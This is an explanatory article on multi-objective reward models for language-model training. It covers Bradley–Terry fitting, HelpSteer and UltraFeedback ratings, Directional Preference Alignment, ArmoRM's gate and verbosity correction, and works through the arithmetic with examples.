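# Multi-objective reward models and Directional Preference Alignment

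## Why one reward score is not enough

A multi-objective reward model grades a language model's answers on several scales, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most reward models give only one number, which stands for how much people would like the answer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score higher. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which uses several scores so that users can state a trade-off in numbers, such as more helpfulness and less verbosity. They can then get answers that follow their chosen trade-off from a single language model.

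### Training a language model from preferences

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, they train the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

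The recipe became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to Lambert, the InstructGPT team used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the last step. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They still rely mainly on RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

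The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the choices to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a deficit of 2 about 0.12. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (the backbone) and add a small layer that turns this list into a score (the head). Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. A pair that the model orders correctly with a lead of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a pair it orders wrongly by the same margin has a loss of 2.13. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, and a reward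 of 7 has no meaning by itself.

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, which makes such answers more likely. DPA uses a version of this method. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one answer is good, but the gain depends on the reward model's ability to identify it.

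Reinforcement learning changes the policy more directly, and it can change it too much, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's probability for it. An answer that the policy has made twice as likely contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point and a small β lets it chase reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, examine the limit in which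 the penalty's weight goes to zero. A fully optimised policy then tends to give one response per prompt, the one with the highest reward, and any preference for a different response drops out of the output altogether.

### What a single number leaves out

Wang and colleagues motivate DPA with three users who compare a longer answer with a shorter one. Two prefer the longer answer, while the third likes concise answers and prefers the shorter one. A scalar reward model, which gives a single score, learns the majority's preference when fitted to all three users, and a policy trained on that score serves the third user badly. The paper's wording reverses the two sides, so that the user who likes concise answers picks the more verbose one. The contradiction disappears if the paper's symbol ≺ is read in the usual sense, with the better answer on the right.

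The paper mislabels this situation a Condorcet paradox. A Condorcet paradox requires a cycle in which a majority prefers the first answer to the second, a majority prefers the second to the third, and a majority prefers the third to the first. In the paper's diagram, two of the three users rank the three answers identically, and the remaining user only swaps the two contested ones. The two users who agree decide every pairwise vote, so no cycle can arise. The example shows only majority aggregation. A single score can represent the majority's ranking here, but it can't also represent the third user's.

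For a true cycle, Liu and colleagues split a population into three equal groups with these rankings, best answer first:

- first, second, third
- second, third, first
- third, first, second

The first answer now beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two thirds to one third. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the first answer would need a higher score than itself. Leaving ties aside, Liu and colleagues prove that a scalar reward can match the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle among n answers approaches one as n grows.

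That second result is probably less damaging than it sounds. It assumes that people draw their rankings at random from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, but real labellers agree about a lot. For example, hardly any of them prefer gibberish. A cycle also doesn't have to include the top-ranked answer. In one of the paper's examples, three answers beat each other in a circle while a fourth beats all of them. Cycles are still a real limit on scalar rewards, but how often they affect the answers a policy ends up giving is an open question.

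Most of the information lost in a single score is lost in more ordinary cases. Suppose two thirds of the labellers choose the longer answer. Bradley–Terry training fits this with a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69, because σ(log 2) = 2/3. It would fit the same difference if every labeller were mildly unsure and chose the longer answer two times out of three. The score therefore can't distinguish disagreement between labellers from uncertainty within each labeller.

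In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the fitted score represents when labellers differ or judge by different criteria. They proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. This is the same as majority rule when there are two answers, but can differ when there are more. In DPA's example, which has three answers, both give the same order. The longer answer wins five sixths of its comparisons with the other two, the shorter one wins two thirds, and the answer that everybody ranks last wins none.

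Borda count does not directly account for how much an answer matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant has a benefit of +10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the other 80%. The average benefit is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which favours mentioning it, yet users' comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. A model fitted by regression to numerical ratings of benefit would recover it. Whether that is better depends on the case, since averaging also gives more influence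 to people with extreme preferences.

The same paper's experiment on merging objectives is the most concrete evidence here for keeping scores apart. The dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, contains pairs of chatbot answers. For half of the pairs, labellers chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers trained one scalar reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

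| Comparisons used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged model falls in between. It keeps most of the agreement on helpfulness but still ranks the harmful answer first in a quarter of cases, because a jailbroken answer does, in a sense, help the person who asked for it. The researchers did not train policies on these reward models, so the percentages are not rates of harmful chatbot behaviour. They do show that the data mixture produced a fixed compromise that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that one could instead train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly, but only if someone recorded which criterion each labeller was using.

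### Reward vectors and the Pareto front

A multi-objective reward model follows that alternative, usually with one network and several outputs. For a prompt x and an answer y it gives a reward vector

r(x, y) = ⟨r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)⟩,

with one entry, or dimension, per objective. Take three answers to the same prompt, with invented scores for helpfulness and verbosity on the 0–100 scale that Wang and colleagues use. Answer A scores (70, 80): helpful and very long. Answer B scores (60, 45), and the brief answer C scores (45, 20).

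One answer Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, where "good" depends on what the user wants. For a user who wants more helpfulness and less verbosity, none of the three answers dominates another. Moving from A to B lowers verbosity by 35 points and helpfulness by 10, and moving from B to C lowers them by another 25 and 15. B would dominate an answer with scores of (55, 50), because B is both more helpful and shorter. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so within it any gain on one objective means a loss on another. Here the front is A, B and C. For a user who wanted long, helpful answers, A would dominate the other two and be the only answer on the front. The same definitions apply to whole policies, using average scores over many prompts.

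Dominance alone can't choose between A, B and C. A weighted sum can:

R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + v_k r_k.

The weights say how much each score counts, and a negative weight penalises a score. In DPA the weights form a preference direction, a vector v of length 1. Fixing the length costs nothing, since doubling all the weights would double every total and leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. Here are the totals for a user who cares only about helpfulness, v = ⟨1, 0⟩, and for one who also wants brevity, v = ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩:

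| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Total at ⟨1, 0⟩ | Total at ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 70 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 60 | 21 |
| C | 45 | 20 | 45 | 24 |

Best-of-n sampling over these three answers would keep A for the first user and C for the second. The total is still a single number, so using several scores helps with disagreement between people only if their weights can differ. A developer who fixes one v for everybody still imposes a single compromise, though a visible one. With a separate v for each user, nobody has to rank the answers for the whole group, so cycles in the group's preferences are no longer an obstacle.

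Other researchers divide the problem by person. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) observes that the most likely reward function is often not the best one for any individual. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate Bradley–Terry reward, which is a weighted sum of features that all types share. This has the same form as the weighted sum above, with the shared features in place of the reward vector. But those features need not have names, and a user who wants to ask for less verbosity needs a dimension that is labeled verbosity and actually measures it.

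### Accuracy, control and meaning

Such a system can go wrong in three separate ways. First, the scores may be inaccurate. If careful raters would give answer B a 40 for helpfulness, then the 60 in the table is wrong, and a policy trained on such scores learns the error. Wang and colleagues call this dependence on the reward model DPA's main limitation.

Control is a property of the policy. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a model controllable if its behaviour varies systematically with the preferences a user states, and they reserve "alignment" for optimisation towards one fixed preference. To test control, one changes v and checks whether the answers move along the front as expected. A policy can pass this test even if the scores are poor measures of their objectives, because the test only checks whether the scores change as the user asks.

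A dimension can also fail to measure what its name suggests, even when its scores match the ratings in the data and the trade-off responds as intended. Raters tend to give longer answers higher marks at equal quality, so a "helpfulness" score can partly reflect length. In that case, some of the 25-point helpfulness gap between A and C would come from length, and the second user in the table would be giving up less real help than it appears. A dimension learned without labels has no name to check, so someone has to work out from its behaviour what it responds to.

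## Training a reward model that gives several scores

A reward model can learn to score verbosity only if somebody has rated answers for verbosity. The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF don't help much, because they record which answer the rater preferred but not why. Developers of multi-objective reward models therefore start from datasets in which each answer has a separate rating for each attribute, and train the model to predict those ratings.

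### Ratings from people and from GPT-4

DPA's reward model was trained on two such datasets. One is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer*, for which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 10,459 prompts, many of which ask for a summary or a rewrite of a supplied text, and generated four answers to each with an in-house language model. About 200 contractors in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained. The contractors rated each answer on its own, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers. Four answers need four sets of ratings, while comparing every pair would take six comparisons.

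Written guidelines define each level. For complexity, 0 means language that a child can follow and 4 means text that an expert could have written. Verbosity depends on the request, so two answers of the same length can get different marks. One example in the guidelines gives a passage about blue light and asks for a summary in two sentences:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
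|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the passage's first sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Covers eye damage and screens, with a technical term | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Covers much the same points in plainer words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a reward vector filled in by hand. The first answer is perfectly coherent but useless to the person who asked, and a single score would hide that. The other two answers differ only in complexity.

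The second dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), uses OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human raters. It contains 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated the four answers together, using a description of each score level, and had to give reasons for its scores. In a separate request, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave an overall score, so each answer has five ratings.

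As a check on GPT-4, three students compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4's judgments matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among win, tie and loss. The students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time, so GPT-4 could stand in for a student about as well as another student could. But the test covered only overall comparisons, so it didn't measure whether GPT-4's honesty ratings match a person's.

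HelpSteer had only one rater per answer. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used at least three, and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best and dropped samples in which a gap of more than two points remained. They and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations, which left 10,681 prompts with two answers each. On a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 and agreement on verbosity from 0.342 to 0.548. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only about 0.43.

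Some of this rise reflects clearer guidelines, but discarding ratings that disagree also raises agreement automatically. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because their preferences differ, and the filter removes those differences along with the mistakes. This loss is tolerable for DPA if people disagree mainly about how much each attribute matters, since each user sets the weights. If they disagree about what counts as helpful, changing the weights can't recover the views that were filtered out.

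### From text to a reward vector

Giving several scores takes little new machinery. The backbone reads the prompt x followed by the answer y. Its last layer then yields a list of d numbers, f(x, y), at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model uses the final position because each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last one covers the whole answer. The head is a matrix W with d rows and k columns, one column per attribute, and the predicted scores are

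r̂(x, y) = Wᵀf(x, y).

Training looks for the values that minimise the squared distance between these predictions and the ratings r, averaged over the dataset:

min E‖Wᵀf(x, y) − r‖².

For each attribute, the best prediction under this loss is the average rating that raters would give the answer. If half of them would rate an answer 1 for helpfulness and the other half 4, the model learns to predict 2.5, a score that none of them would give. A reward vector separates helpfulness from verbosity, but each score is still an average over raters.

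When developers train on several datasets at once, most answers lack some of the ratings. Suppose a model has three outputs: helpfulness and verbosity as HelpSteer defines them, and honesty as UltraFeedback defines it. All three run from 0 to 100. The second blue-light summary has HelpSteer ratings of 4 and 2, which become 100 and 50, and it has no honesty rating. With invented predictions, the loss for this answer is:

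| Output | Rating | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer) | 100 | 80 | −20 | 400 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | 50 | 60 | +10 | 100 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | none | 35 | none | skipped |

The total loss is 500. The gradient for each rated column of W is twice its error times f(x, y), so a training step raises the helpfulness score and lowers the verbosity score. The honesty column has a gradient of zero and does not change. Replacing the missing honesty rating with 0 would have added 35² = 1,225 to the loss, more than the other two squared errors combined, and would have trained the model to give the answer a low honesty score even though nobody had rated its honesty.

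The honesty score can still shift if training also updates the backbone, because every column uses the same features. ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs from much the same team as DPA, avoids this. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze the backbone of an existing scalar reward model and fitted only W. With fixed features, the loss splits into 19 separate linear regressions, which the team solved on a CPU. Adding a twentieth attribute would not change the other 19 scores. The drawback is that the head must predict every attribute from features that earlier training shaped to predict one overall preference.

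### Merging datasets

ArmoRM's 19 attributes come from eight datasets. The rules for merging them, documented in the paper's appendix, include skipping missing ratings, as in the example above, and converting every scale linearly to the range from 0 to 1. A HelpSteer rating r becomes r/4, a rating on a 1–5 scale becomes (r − 1)/4, and a safe-or-unsafe label becomes 1 or 0. A raw rating of 3 therefore becomes 0.75 in HelpSteer and 0.5 in UltraFeedback.

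If the backbone is also being trained, attributes with wider scales would dominate its training. An error of a quarter of the range gives a squared error of 1² = 1 on a 0–4 scale and 25² = 625 on a 0–100 scale. For a frozen backbone like ArmoRM's, the common range matters later, when a gate adds up the scores.

The ArmoRM paper's appendix lists UltraFeedback's scale as 1–10, but its main text describes five levels, and Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each of the four aspects from 1 to 5. The discrepancy could matter because the formula for a 1–10 scale turns a top mark of 5 into 0.44.

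ArmoRM also has separate outputs for similar attributes. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, and HelpSteer's correctness is much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness, but Wang and colleagues keep them separate because different judges rated them under different rubrics. In the blue-light example, the copied first sentence is true, but it gets only 1 out of 4 for correctness because HelpSteer's raters are told to count missing content against it. A judge who looked only for false statements could give it full marks for truthfulness. A merged output would have to predict both marks at once, so it would predict a score between them. It might also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles and adjust its standard to match. The one exception is a small set of mathematics answers, which shares UltraFeedback's output for instruction-following.

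### DPA's reward model

For DPA, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together. A linear head outputs ten scores, one for each of the five attributes in each dataset, and the team rescaled all ratings to 0–100. They also kept the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the next token. They report that this made the scores more accurate and that they noticed no drawbacks. It probably helps because it keeps the backbone from losing general language ability while it learns to predict ratings.

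DPA then uses only five of the ten outputs. Its "helpfulness" is the average of UltraFeedback's instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness scores, and its "verbosity" is HelpSteer's verbosity score. It doesn't use HelpSteer's helpfulness score, which comes from human ratings. So when a user asks DPA for more helpfulness and less verbosity, helpfulness is defined by GPT-4's ratings and verbosity by those of NVIDIA's contractors.

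Averaging also loses some of the detail that several scores were supposed to preserve. An answer rated 4 out of 5 on all four aspects scores 75, and so does an answer rated 5 on three aspects and 1 on truthfulness, since (100 + 100 + 100 + 0)/4 = 75. When the averages match like this, the score doesn't train DPA's policy to prefer the more truthful answer.

The verbosity score has a different weakness. DPA applies it to answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, but UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so the model learned verbosity only from HelpSteer. HelpSteer's answers all came from one language model and average about 500 characters, or very roughly 125 tokens, while UltraFeedback's average 305 tokens. The model therefore has to score answers that are often much longer than those it learned verbosity from. It also learned the two sides of DPA's trade-off from separate sets of answers. The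 scores may still be accurate, but low error on each dataset's own attributes would not be enough to show that they work well together.

### Ratings or comparisons

Developers often turn ratings into pairs for ordinary reward-model training, which loses the size of the difference between ratings. ArmoRM's paper gives the example of one pair of answers rated 1 and 5 and another rated 2 and 3. Both pairs get the same label, "the second answer is better". The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the model's scores apart equally hard in both pairs if they start with the same score difference. Regression on the 0–100 scale keeps a target gap of 100 points in the first pair and 25 in the second.

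Ratings also fix a zero point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, so a Bradley–Terry score of 4 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better answer than a 2 on another. Wang and colleagues say an advantage of HelpSteer2's ratings is that scores learned from them can be compared across prompts. These comparisons are valid only as far as raters apply the scale consistently, and DPA doesn't need them when it picks the best of several answers to the same prompt.

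However, comparisons can record differences that a coarse scale misses, since two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better. NVIDIA's raters also compared the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" and wrote down their reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which released this data, reports that the raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

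The same people had rated and compared the same answers, so the team could test the two formats fairly. They trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model and measured how often each version picked the better answer on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes, squared error | 92.4% |
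| Ratings of helpfulness only, squared error | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |

These differences are small. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards did better than training on either alone, and the best version scored 94.1%. Data quality seems to matter much more than format. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the same Llama 3 model scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The newer dataset also has different prompts and answers from stronger models, so the gain can't all be due to better rating.

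The table also shows that predicting four extra attributes didn't make the model better at picking the better answer. This weakens the case for using multi-objective reward models to improve accuracy. It matters less for DPA, which needs a verbosity score so that users can ask for less verbose answers, and RewardBench doesn't test that.

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3, contains pairs of answers with preference labels and human-written critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these critiques to train generative reward models, which write an assessment of both answers before choosing one. A critique can describe a flaw that none of the five attributes covers, but it doesn't give users a number to adjust.

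### Where the ratings run short

Each labelled dimension needs thousands of ratings of its attribute, and human ratings are expensive. Wang and colleagues included HelpSteer in DPA's training data specifically because it had verbosity ratings. A user who wanted to control humour, for example, would first need a new dataset. Datasets also cover some kinds of prompts better than others. NVIDIA removed non-English prompts and prompts with snippets of common programming languages from HelpSteer2 because its raters, all based in the United States, could not be expected to judge them. A model trained on HelpSteer2 will still give a correctness score to a Python function or a French letter, even though the dataset has no ratings of such answers.

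Machine raters are cheaper than people, but they have their own biases. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favour answers because of their position, length or style. They also found GPT-4 less reliable on reasoning tasks, where it gave their model more losses and fewer ties than human judges did. When an expert worked out the right answers, the results were closer to the human verdicts. A reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings will tend to learn such errors, and averaging four aspects won't remove a bias that all four share. The HelpSteer paper also points out that OpenAI's terms forbade using GPT-4's output to develop competing models, which was one of NVIDIA's reasons for paying people instead.

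### Criteria written for each prompt

A language model can also score an attribute from a written definition, without a trained head. In the system that *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes, the model reads the definition of an attribute such as verbosity and scores all the candidate answers together, repeating this several times to make the scores more reliable. Adding an attribute requires a new definition instead of a new dataset, but the list of attributes stays the same from prompt to prompt.

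Rubric-based rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, replace that fixed list with criteria written for each prompt. A person or a language model writes the criteria, and a judge model checks the answer against each one. For the blue-light passage, a rubric might require exactly two sentences that mention the risk to the eyes and screens. The copied first sentence fails all three criteria, while the other two summaries meet them. The developer adds up the points, perhaps weighting some criteria more heavily, and trains the policy on the total.

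Such criteria are more concrete than "correctness from 0 to 4", which should make them easier to judge consistently. But a judge can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about the details. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3's pairs by comparing judge models' critiques with those that people wrote. When the judges picked the right answer, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These percentages are only a rough guide to rubric scoring, because the judges were comparing answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched all the critiques against the human ones, including its own. Still, anyone who wants to weight criteria differently for different users needs the individual scores to be right as well as the total.

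A preference direction also needs dimensions that mean the same thing for every prompt. The blue-light rubric gives three marks, and a rubric for a letter of condolence might give six unrelated ones, so the numbers in a direction like ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ would not correspond to the same qualities in both. Someone who wants shorter answers would need a criterion about length in every rubric. This may be one reason researchers who work on control still use fixed attributes. *ORBIT* (2026), for example, tests a steering method on HelpSteer's helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving each criterion a tag, such as content, safety or length, and averaging the marks under each tag. Users could then set weights for the tags, although a high content score would mean something different for each prompt.

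## Combining the scores into one reward

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need a single reward, so the scores in a reward vector have to be combined. The simplest method is a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt. Other methods let the weights depend on the prompt or on the answer.

### Fixed weights

The two reward models trained on HelpSteer2 each score the five HelpSteer attributes from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues published the weights they used to combine these scores on RewardBench.

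| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 (probably) |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The paper prints the larger model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", which is probably a misprint for 0.3. The model has nine outputs, four of them unused, and reading the comma as a separator would give ten weights.

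The previous section listed HelpSteer's ratings for three summaries of a passage about blue light. With the 70B model's weights, the copied first sentence gets

0.65 × 0 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1 − 0.40 × 1 = 2.75.

The summary with a technical term gets 8.45 and the plainer one 7.90. The copied sentence scores much lower, as it should. Both summaries have full marks for helpfulness, but the technical one scores higher only because of its extra point of complexity. With a fixed positive weight, harder language raises the score on every prompt, including a question from a child. The negative weight on verbosity also applies to every prompt, so an answer that is one point more verbose needs half a point more correctness to get the same score.

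Wang and colleagues say they searched for the best weights. They also give a shorter formula, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and report that it best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench's prompts. Its three weights match those in the 70B model's formula, so the team probably tuned the full set on RewardBench too. That would make the models' RewardBench scores slightly too high, though five weights can't overfit nearly 3,000 pairs by much.

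Weights from such a search are chosen to predict the benchmark's labels, so they needn't match what anyone values. In HelpSteer2's ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking. This may be why the two models have such different weights on helpfulness. The negative weight on verbosity is also hard to interpret, because verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness in the same ratings, so the raters hardly favoured or punished wordy answers. The −0.40 may partly cancel the bonus for complexity, if complex answers also tend to be long.

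The team used the shorter formula, which ignores verbosity, to train policies. Answers to a standard set of test questions averaged 1,514 characters before reinforcement learning and 1,497 after. Leaving out the penalty did not make the answers longer, but the run lasted only 64 steps.

### Llama 2's switch

Fixed weights give safety the same importance in a request for a poem as in a request for help with a weapon. Meta avoided this in Llama 2, a family of language models that it released in 2023. Touvron and colleagues describe two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each with a score between 0 and 1. The reward uses one score at a time:

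- the safety score, if the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases

The 0.15 threshold catches unsafe answers to innocent prompts. It prevents high helpfulness from making up for a very low safety score, which could happen in a weighted sum.

The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. Suppose two answers to an ordinary prompt both score 0.10 for helpfulness, and their safety scores are 0.14 and 0.16. The less safe answer gets a reward of 0.14, while the safer one gets only 0.10, because the rule compares the first answer's safety score with the second's helpfulness score as if they were on the same scale. This can only happen when an answer is nearly useless, so it probably matters little in practice.

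### ArmoRM's gate

ArmoRM replaces a hand-written switch with a learned one. As the previous section described, it has 19 scores, which Wang and colleagues fitted by linear regression on the frozen backbone of a Llama-3 8B reward model. They then added a gate, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The gate reads the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt and produces 19 numbers, z₁ to z₁₉. The backbone computes those features anyway on its way to the answer, so the gate adds little cost. A softmax turns the numbers into weights:

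gᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₉)).

No weight can be negative, and the weights always sum to 1. The reward is the weighted average

R = g₁r′₁ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉,

where r′ᵢ is score i after a correction for verbosity.

Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that could easily trigger unsafe answers, and helpfulness to count more on mathematics problems. Nobody labelled prompts with the right weights, though. The gate learns them from ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss

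−log σ(s · (R_chosen − R_rejected)),

while the backbone and the 19 scores stay frozen. If people chose the safer of two answers to a prompt, a training step shifts weight towards the scores on which that answer leads.

The scale s is learned and starts at 100. Without it, the predicted probabilities could never be very high, because R is an average of scores that lie roughly between 0 and 1. If one answer's R is 0.11 higher than the other's, the predicted probability that people prefer it would be only σ(0.11) = 0.53 without the scale, but with s = 100 it is σ(11), which is above 0.9999.

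The gate's only input is the prompt, so all answers to that prompt get the same weights. This keeps the comparison between them consistent, but the weights can't change when a danger appears only in an answer. For example, if the gate gives safety a weight of 0.05 on a question about cleaning a bathroom, and one answer recommends mixing chemicals that produce a toxic gas, a drop from 1 to 0 on safety lowers that answer's reward by only 0.05. The other objectives share the remaining weight of 0.95, so scoring 0.06 higher on each of them would add 0.057 and more than offset the drop. Llama 2's threshold would catch the same answer, provided that the safety model gave it a low enough score.

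The gate also has no information about who sent the prompt, and it is trained on the pooled choices of many people. Two users who ask the same question therefore get the same trade-off, even if one wants brevity and the other wants detail.

### The verbosity correction

Weights that can't be negative create a problem with length. Wang and colleagues report that most of ArmoRM's scores correlate strongly with its verbosity score. A weighted average of them would inherit this bias, and the gate has no way to subtract verbosity as HelpSteer2's fixed weights do. The team therefore subtracts it from each score before the gate's weights apply:

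r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose.

Here r_verbose is the output trained on HelpSteer's verbosity ratings. The team chose each λᵢ so that r′ᵢ has a Spearman correlation of zero with r_verbose over the answers in UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is 1 if two scores rank the answers identically, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if answers ranked higher on one tend to rank neither higher nor lower on the other. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λᵢ would be the slope of a straight line fitted to the score against verbosity, Cov(rᵢ, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose). There is no such formula for Spearman correlation, but one can search for the λᵢ that brings the correlation to zero.

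Take two answers with invented scores, a gate that gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, and λ = 0.3 for both:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Total, uncorrected | Total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Shorter | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The longer answer's helpfulness falls to 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.53 and its correctness to 0.43, so its combined reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.49. The shorter answer's scores fall much less, and it now has the higher reward.

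Because the gate's weights sum to 1, the reward can also be written as

R = Σ gᵢrᵢ − (Σ gᵢλᵢ) · r_verbose.

For the longer answer this is 0.76 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.49, as before. The correction therefore restores a negative weight on verbosity, and the size of that weight depends on which scores the gate weights most heavily. The ranking can be sensitive to λ. Before the correction, the longer answer's reward was 0.04 higher and its verbosity score was 0.50 higher, so any λ above 0.08 would reverse the order.

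Zero correlation over a whole dataset does not mean that length has no effect on a particular prompt. Suppose that half of the prompts ask for explanations and half ask for short facts, with the same average score and the same spread of verbosity in each half. On explanations, a score rises by 0.6 for each unit of verbosity. On short facts, it doesn't change with verbosity at all. The average slope is 0.3, so λ = 0.3 brings the overall correlation to zero:

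| Prompt | Slope before | Slope after | Effect of 0.5 more verbosity, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Short fact | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 |

Longer explanations still get a bonus, though a smaller one, and longer factual answers now get a penalty. If the gate weights this score mainly for explanations, the final reward will favour longer answers overall, even though the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity.

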